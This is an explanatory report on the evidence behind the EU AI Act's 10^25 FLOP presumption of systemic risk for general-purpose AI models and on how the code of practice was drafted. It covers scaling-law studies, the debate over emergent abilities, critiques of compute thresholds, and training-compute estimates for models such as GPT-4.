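# The evidence behind the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold and its code of practice for general-purpose AI

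## What the law presumes and how the code was written

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications, and the duties for these depend on how they are used. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, the large neural networks that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train and other firms build into their own products. Its duties cover the model itself, whatever its eventual use, and have applied since 2 August 2025.

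A few general-purpose AI models are labelled as posing "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties for the companies that provide them. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. EU lawmakers left the practical detail of the duties to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025. The experts had no power to change the threshold, and the evidence for it has to be judged by different standards from the evidence for the code.

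### Who falls under the rules

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official wording of three definitions that build on one another. A general-purpose AI model (point 63) "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. High-impact capabilities (point 64) match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk (point 65) is a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from how widely people and businesses use the model (its reach), or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

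The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard changes as those models improve. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may be ordinary two years later and no longer meet the definition, although the model itself has not changed. Much of the later argument about the threshold comes from the mismatch between this changing standard and a fixed number of operations.

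A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Training a neural network consists almost entirely of such steps, so their total measures how much computing went into the model. Chip makers use a related unit, FLOP *per second*, for a processor's speed. A processor that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of them, working together without any losses, would need about twelve days. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer document of March 2025, puts the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros, based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. According to the Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under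 the AI Act*, it treats a model as general-purpose if the model can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

A model can acquire systemic-risk status by two routes, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces in their current form. One is to have high-impact capabilities, as judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so nobody has to measure them first. A model trained with less compute would still meet the condition if it matched the most advanced models on suitable tests.

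The other route is designation by the Commission. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex lists the criteria, including the number of business users. This route exists because a model of middling ability may still have a large impact if much of the economy depends on it.

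Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, or supplement them with benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that lets it make these changes without reopening the whole law.

### The standard the threshold has to meet

The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before the binding articles, do not create duties, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles. In Recital 111, the lawmakers set out what a good threshold would be. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds and benchmarks should both be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk".

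That is a demanding test with three parts, and training compute might predict some better than others. It might predict well how many kinds of task a model can do and how well it does them, but predict poorly how much harm follows. Harm also depends on who uses the model, with what tools and behind what safeguards. A study that relates compute to test scores therefore supports only the link between compute and capability, and evidence about risk has to come from elsewhere.

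Elsewhere in the same recital, lawmakers described compute much more modestly, as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act entered into force. The phrase refers only to capabilities and allows for other approximations. They called 10^25 an "initial threshold", which the Commission should adjust as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. So lawmakers did not claim in the text that 10^25 FLOP was already strongly predictive. They appear to have adopted a workable first measure and written down the standard that it, or its successor, should meet.

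The recital also counts all compute used before deployment for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long initial run over a large body of data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (artificial training examples). A provider therefore cannot stay under the threshold by reporting only its largest single run, but outsiders who try to estimate the total have more to guess at.

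### Notification and the right to object

*Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets the capability condition to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will be met. The second case is the usual one for compute, because companies reserve processors for a large training run well in advance and so generally know the total before training ends. In its March 2025 document, the Commission makes clear that it expects talks to begin early in development. If it finds out that a provider has failed to notify, it may itself designate the model.

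When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue against the classification. It must show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics", even though it meets the condition. The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then counts as one with systemic risk.

On a plain reading, an objection under Article 52 has to be about the particular model. A company that thinks compute is a bad measure in general has a reason to lobby for a delegated act, but it does not obviously have a case there. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, which is inconvenient for a firm with a launch date.

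Providers of designated models may separately ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the designation and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission upholds the designation, they must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

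### What the status requires

All providers of general-purpose models owe some paperwork: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text that this compliance company checked against the official version:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
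- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Releasing a model openly does not lift these duties, although it does exempt ordinary general-purpose models from part of the documentation.

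Article 55 states the duties briefly and does not specify which risks to look for, how much testing is enough, or when a risk is low enough to go ahead. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

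### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants, alongside a public consultation that drew almost 430 submissions. The opening plenary took place online on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, among them model providers, firms that build on their models, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders. The work then went to four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with systemic risk, and together they produced what became the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's announcement of *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced the independent experts whom the AI Office had chosen to lead them:

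- Working Group 2, on identifying and assessing risks: Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna as chair, with Marta Ziosi, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Alexander Zacherl, who had helped to build the technical teams of the UK's AI Safety Institute, as vice-chairs.
- Working Group 3, on technical mitigation: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning and Turing Award winner, as chair, with Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center in Berlin, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge who had co-founded the UK institute, as vice-chairs.
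- Working Group 4, on companies' internal governance: Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, as chair, with Markus Anderljung, a researcher on AI regulation and compute governance, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, as vice-chairs.

Several of these people had already written, or were then writing, the kind of research a code like this would draw on. Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review that 30 countries supported. The drafters therefore probably knew the literature well, but this doesn't show which studies influenced them on which points.

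The chairs produced three drafts. The Commission published the first on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The working groups discussed it the following week, and participants submitted 354 written comments. The second draft followed on 19 December, when the Commission promised a third for the week of 17 February (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third draft came on 11 March 2025 and contained 16 safety and security commitments for providers of systemic-risk models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

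Model providers had a channel that other participants lacked. Besides taking part in the plenary, they met the chairs in dedicated workshops in each round, starting on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The AI Office took minutes to share with everyone else. Member state representatives also met the chairs, and in March 2025 the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream firms.

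Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The European Commission says the process involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the four duties of Article 55 into a procedure. A signatory adopts a written safety framework, identifies the systemic risks its model might pose, analyses each one, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the whole cycle at least once before placing the model on the market.

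In one of the chapter's recitals, the signatories endorse the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data on a systemic risk are too scarce or too poor for a full assessment. They also accept that they should consider current trends in model development when identifying risks. This is a lower standard of evidence than Recital 111 sets for thresholds, which are supposed to be strong predictors. A precautionary assessment can include a risk on which there is little data, as long as there is reason to take it seriously. It would therefore be a mistake to fault the code's list of risks for not meeting the standard for thresholds, or to defend the threshold by appealing to precaution.

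The experts drafting the code could not change the threshold, because the Commission's March 2025 document excluded definitions and the criteria or thresholds for classification from the code. It referred to a separate research project on classification at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The chairs and vice-chairs still gave their view in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They wrote that they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They thought 10^25 might have been appropriate when the Act passed but might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, explore measures other than compute, and set up a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption.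 So they did not fully trust the rule that decides which providers their text applies to, and its demands make most sense for a small group of very large developers.

### What applies now

The Commission and the member states have since endorsed the code as adequate. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). For the first year the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can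 now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Holistic AI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list Articles 51, 52 or 55 among the changes, and the consolidated text still sets the presumption at 10^25. The Commission's fact page on general-purpose models describes that threshold as "currently under review".

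## Scaling research: why training compute was taken as a sign of capability and risk

Treating training compute as a sign of systemic risk requires two inferences, first that models trained with more compute are more capable, and second that more capable models pose more risk. Under Recital 111, thresholds should strongly predict both capabilities and systemic risk. When EU lawmakers settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, machine-learning researchers had been measuring how compute relates to performance for almost four years. There was no comparable body of measurement on how performance relates to risk, and most of the careful writing about that link came later.

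### Compute and prediction error

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss.

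Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how far it comes down. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained a large number of transformers, the network design behind most of today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, along with the network's shape, the length of the passages it read and the number of passages it processed at once. Shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. Scale mattered a great deal, and in a regular way. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss followed a power law:

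L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is cut into tokens. Each tenfold rise in C divides the loss by 10^0.05, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no departure from it at the upper end, though they noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

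Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to the results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The constant 1.69 is a floor on the loss, an estimate of how unpredictable natural text would be even to a perfect model. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

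For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If compute rises tenfold and the increase is split evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of about 3.2 and the loss falls to 1.86. The total loss drops by less than 4%, although the part above the floor shrinks by 29%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. The second decimal of the loss is uncertain, because the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. But both studies find a small, predictable gain from a large increase in compute.

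Neither team's experiments came near 10^25 FLOP. Counting six operations per parameter per token, the largest model Kaplan and colleagues trained took about 10^21 FLOP on their standard schedule, roughly a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes at fixed budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and had only two comparable runs at large scale, both near 6 × 10^23. They extrapolated to a budget of 10^25 FLOP and estimated that the best model size would be about 280 billion parameters, but warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws in general as local empirical fits whose slope can change between experimental regimes.

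Later data filled much of the gap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, reproduces an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reach a lower loss. The link between compute and loss is therefore well supported.

The two teams disagreed about how to divide training compute between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their own advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters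 and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. A regulator with only the FLOP count could not have told the two models apart, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a larger collection, their averages were 65.1% and 54.4%.

### From prediction error to skills

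The Act defines high-impact capabilities by what a model can do, which is hard to infer from a 0.07 fall in loss. People who tried to forecast skills did poorly. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which the trouble went deeper than a poor forecast. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that no one could have extrapolated it from the smaller models. In their graphs, scores stay near the level of random guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climb. The points at which this happened lie far apart:

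| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Solving maths word problems by step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 1 × 10^23 |
| Answering MMLU questions better than chance | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

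GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, had failed the test in the last row, and its developers suspected the network's design and suggested trying a different one. PaLM then passed with a similar design and more compute. Even the same ability could appear at different amounts of compute in different models, as arithmetic improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and at 10^23 for LaMDA. Wei and colleagues said that better data could let smaller models gain an ability, and they did not claim that any particular scale was necessary. Every entry in their list is below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the highest is a quarter of it. Their survey therefore gave lawmakers a reason to expect surprises from larger models, but no information on what happens at the threshold.

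Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the way the tests were scored. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score on about one question in a thousand. At 80% per digit it scores on 11% of questions, and at 95% on 60%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave partial credit for addition problems, performance rose gradually with model size.

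Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that the loss on six of their tasks improved even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they argued that this neither explained why the scores rose sharply when they did nor let anyone predict at what scale they would. Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists also thought the Stanford work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

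Later experiments mostly support the view that the choice of metric does not fully explain sudden jumps in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, a measure of error that also changes smoothly. All three began to improve only once the training loss had dropped past a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looked at models that learn to add numbers. Runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters, some with the skill and some without, even on a smooth measure. If that holds for large models, two runs with identical compute can end up with different abilities. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),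 concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also gives an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues that is more practical for a regulator. People usually care about the all-or-nothing measure. For example, a program that passes only some of its tests is of little use to whoever has to run it. Researchers may also identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, too late for it to serve as a warning.

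*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calculated the correlation between compute and test scores separately for each question in a range of benchmarks. It found that predictability depends heavily on whether one scores the model's probability for the right answer against its whole vocabulary or only against the answer options given. Summing up the evidence for the Commission in 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, well enough to allow some prediction on existing benchmarks, but does not reliably predict performance on a single task.

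Training compute best predicts a model's average error in guessing the next token. This is awkward for the EU's purposes because regulators worry mostly about specific capabilities that are far removed from that measure, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or helping with a step in making a pathogen.

Defenders of the threshold do not always acknowledge that this dispute also affects their case. If abilities appear without warning, compute is a poor predictor of them, but there is a good precautionary reason to watch the largest models, where new abilities would turn up. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, compute becomes a better predictor and the precautionary reason weakens. Defenders can justify 10^25 on either ground, but it is harder to rely fully on both.

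### What was available in December 2023

The Council and the Parliament reached agreement on the Act in December 2023. The two scaling studies, the survey by Wei and colleagues and the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues were all public by then, so negotiators and their advisers could have known that loss falls predictably with compute and that individual skills might not improve as predictably. There were also a few policy proposals, mainly a 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models led by Markus Anderljung, later one of the code's vice-chairs. It was one of the few works to suggest thresholds based on training compute. The existence of these works does not show that anyone in the negotiations used them.

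According to the volume by Erben and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre had been advising on the Act since 2020 but began its dedicated study of the technical side of the rules for general-purpose AI only after the agreement. The main defences and criticisms of compute thresholds appeared in 2024, so they could have informed the code of practice but not the threshold. The legal critiques from August and September 2025 came too late to inform either.

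### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the most detailed case for using compute in regulation. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Heim later co-wrote the JRC study with nearly the same title. They argued that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they called training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

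Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk. How dangerous a given capability is depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to do harm and how skilled they are, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong, all of which are factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler also argued that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, which makes the models' failures more harmful. But more capable models also fail less often, and Heim and Koessler conceded that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

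Hoffmann and colleagues provided some of the little evidence on the link between capability and risk that predates the agreement. They drew 25,000 samples of text from Chinchilla and from Gopher and rated them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference, although Chinchilla was clearly the better model. The result shows that a harm need not grow with capability, but it cannot settle much about systemic risk, which is very different from offensive language.

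Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the only candidate measure available before a model is trained. Developers can estimate it in advance at little cost, and cloud companies could check it without seeing the model. It is hard to game, because a company that cuts its compute without changing its methods will get a weaker model, whereas it might understate a benchmark score without losing anything. Compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold keeps small firms out of scope. Risk estimates and capability tests track danger better, but they require a model that already exists, and user numbers are unknown until release.

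They concluded from this only that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that the results of that examination should determine which safeguards are necessary. They argued that the cruder the measure, the cheaper to comply with and the easier to reverse the duties it triggers should be. They pointed to precedents such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

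They thought the AI Act mostly fitted this pattern, since a filter is meant to trigger duties such as notification and model evaluation. The duties to mitigate risks and to secure the model go further, but they expected the code of practice to scale these according to test results. They also welcomed the right to object under Article 52 as a way to exempt models that turn out to be harmless. They were probably too optimistic about this, since the Act exempts a model only "exceptionally" and because of its own specific characteristics. They disagreed with the recital that counts compute from fine-tuning and similar work towards the total, writing that scaling laws describe the compute of the main training run, so there was no empirical basis for the larger sum.

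Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published in June of that year, set compute beside two other kinds of limit:

| Limit on | How well it tracks risk | How easy it is to measure | Role they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very imperfectly | Easy, and early in development | Filter for models that need scrutiny and precautions |
| Capabilities | Better than compute | Harder than compute, easier than risk | Main trigger for additional safeguards |
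| Risk (likelihood and severity of harm) | Directly, in principle | Estimates are still highly unreliable | Guide for where to set the capability limits |

Other industries limit risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues argued that a compute threshold does not define how much risk is acceptable in this way, and that a company has not shown its model is safe enough just by keeping training compute below 10^25 floating-point operations.

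Similarly, in the finished code, compute determines which providers must carry out a risk assessment, and the assessment determines which safeguards they add. Anderljung helped write the code, so the drafters almost certainly knew of the idea, but no public record shows that they took it from this paper.

### Hooker's objection

In July 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which rejects the approach. In passages quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that developers can make a model more capable after training, by letting it compute for longer on each answer, without adding to the operations that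 the law counts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also describes this as a threat to the whole strategy.

In the August 2024 revision of their paper, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but had paid too little attention to the purpose of compute thresholds and had described the existing rules inaccurately. Both sides accept that compute is a poor measure of risk and that what a given amount of compute indicates changes over time. They disagree about what a regulator should do in the meantime. Even if Hooker is right about these weaknesses, compute can still be justified as an initial filter if no better measure is available early on and wrongly including a model does little harm.

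*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on these grounds. It argues that compute and cost "may be the only tenable proxy available" until government agencies can evaluate models well themselves, and that if companies only have to register, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. This reasoning fits the EU's notification duty well, but it fits Article 55 less well, because that article also requires providers to run adversarial tests, reduce risks and protect the model against theft. These duties would impose real costs on a company wrongly caught by the threshold, so the case for using compute as a filter depends on such companies having a workable way out.

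Hooker's objection is stronger for models that the threshold misses. If a model that poses systemic risk falls below the threshold, it does not get the closer look that would reveal the mistake. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, but someone has to notice the model first.

### Is advanced capability the same as systemic risk?

The legal scholar Carey (2025) argued in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the threshold rests on two mistaken assumptions: that models below it cannot pose systemic risk, and that risk grows in proportion to compute. His counter-example was a smaller model that poses systemic risk because operators build it into critical infrastructure, while a larger model poses none. He also cited EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which show how a law can outlast the provisional finding behind it. The rules relied on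 the scientific view that letting small fish escape protects the stock, but experts later questioned this because catching only the large fish leaves a poorer breeding stock.

Carey's reading of the Act is somewhat uncharitable. Article 51 presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations have high-impact capabilities, but it does not say that risk is proportional to compute. Nor does it treat models below the threshold as safe, since the Commission can designate them as having systemic risk. His criticism is stronger against the next step, because the Act classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk without requiring anyone to show how those capabilities could lead to large-scale harm.

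Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, called that step a "conceptual error". In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system, typically because one failure sets off others. It depends on how institutions are connected, not on how sophisticated any one of them is. The AI Act instead limits the term to risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and so to the most advanced models. The paper's counter-examples from ordinary technology include image generators well behind the state of the art that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women.

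Hacker and colleagues considered three readings of "specific to" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The first covers only categories of risk that the most advanced models alone pose. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The second covers risks that are markedly higher in the most advanced models, as when a new model gives a would-be bomb-maker much more help than an old one. The third covers any risk from abilities that advanced models have, including ordinary ones such as writing text, which would bring in large-scale discrimination and invented facts. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred an open reading like the third, but concluded that the law as it stands supports the second, citing the Commission's guidelines and the Act's own reliance on benchmarks and compute.

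On that reading, high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient. A provider with near-perfect safeguards could have one of the world's most advanced models without posing a systemic risk. Scaling laws would then support only the first half of the classification, that the model is probably among the most capable. Erben and colleagues, who recommended keeping a compute threshold, wrote that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

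Hacker and colleagues accepted that a legislature may choose to put heavy duties only on models above a certain amount of compute, whether to spare small firms, set a clear rule, or focus enforcement where it matters most. They objected that the Act presents this choice as a finding about where systemic risk exists. They would define systemic risk broadly and list separately the criteria that decide which models fall under Article 55. This would come close to the filter that Heim and Koessler described, and it would stop an older model from losing its systemic-risk status merely because a competitor has released a better one.

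## Estimates of existing models: how the line came to be drawn at 10^25

Scaling research gave EU negotiators a reason to classify models by training compute, but it did not identify a threshold. Negotiators could still find out roughly which existing models would fall above or below a proposed threshold. By late 2023, the leading companies had largely stopped publishing how they trained their models, so outsiders had to estimate their training compute. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the most important model for this purpose, they worked from leaked figures.

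### Two ways to estimate training compute

Outsiders use two methods, which the European Commission (2025) has since taken up in its guidelines for providers under the names "architecture-based" and "hardware-based". The architecture-based method starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter when it processes a token. Working backwards from the error to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

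The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it can perform, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is often between 30% and 50%, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

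GPT-3's training compute is easy to estimate because OpenAI published its design in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold and closely matches OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23.

Meta published the inputs for both methods when it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, too late to affect the negotiations but useful as a check. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chip, whose peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, but Meta measured utilisation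 of 38% to 43%, which reduces the total to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25. That is 10% to 25% higher than the first estimate, probably because the hours include restarts and other work that the formula leaves out. Both estimates are around four times the threshold, so the gap does not affect Llama's status, but a similar gap could change the status of a model close to the threshold.

### What anyone knew about GPT-4

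OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and withheld its size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. That July an industry newsletter published what it presented as inside information. According to the leak, OpenAI had run about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% of their peak speed, which is 312 trillion operations per second. The middle of each range gives:

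25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI, which keeps the most widely used database of such figures, put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. Only the chip's peak speed is a published fact, and OpenAI has never confirmed the other inputs.

The architecture-based method gives the same result, but its inputs came from the same leak, so the agreement shows only that the leak was consistent with itself. The leak described a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts of which only a few work on each token. It gave 1.8 trillion parameters in total, about 280 billion of them active at a time, and 13 trillion training tokens. Six times 280 billion times 13 trillion is about 2.2 × 10^25. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters would instead give 1.4 × 10^26, more than six times as much.

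The estimate is a more reliable guide to whether GPT-4 exceeds 10^25 than this may suggest. GPT-4 would fall below the line only if the leaked figures for chips, days and utilisation were too high by a combined factor of more than two. That is possible, but no one has offered evidence for it. The more serious weakness is that the EU had no comparable information, even leaked, for several of GPT-4's rivals.

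### Compute arrives late in the negotiations

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, did not mention general-purpose AI. Few people outside the field had heard of it then. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to put duties on every provider of a foundation model, the usual term at the time for a large general-purpose model. Its version had no tiers and so needed no threshold.

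Compute entered the legislative debate late, according to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). AI governance researchers had proposed measuring it, and in July 2023 Markus Anderljung and his co-authors offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cut-off above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. In September the non-profit The Future Society published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a plan aimed at the Act. It had three tiers, with about 10 providers in the strictest, 14 in the middle one (including 6 of those 10) and more than 400 makers of generative AI products in the lightest. The Future Society wanted to sort models by the generality of their capabilities, which it thought predicted risk "quite well", and to use training compute as a stand-in until someone found a better measure.

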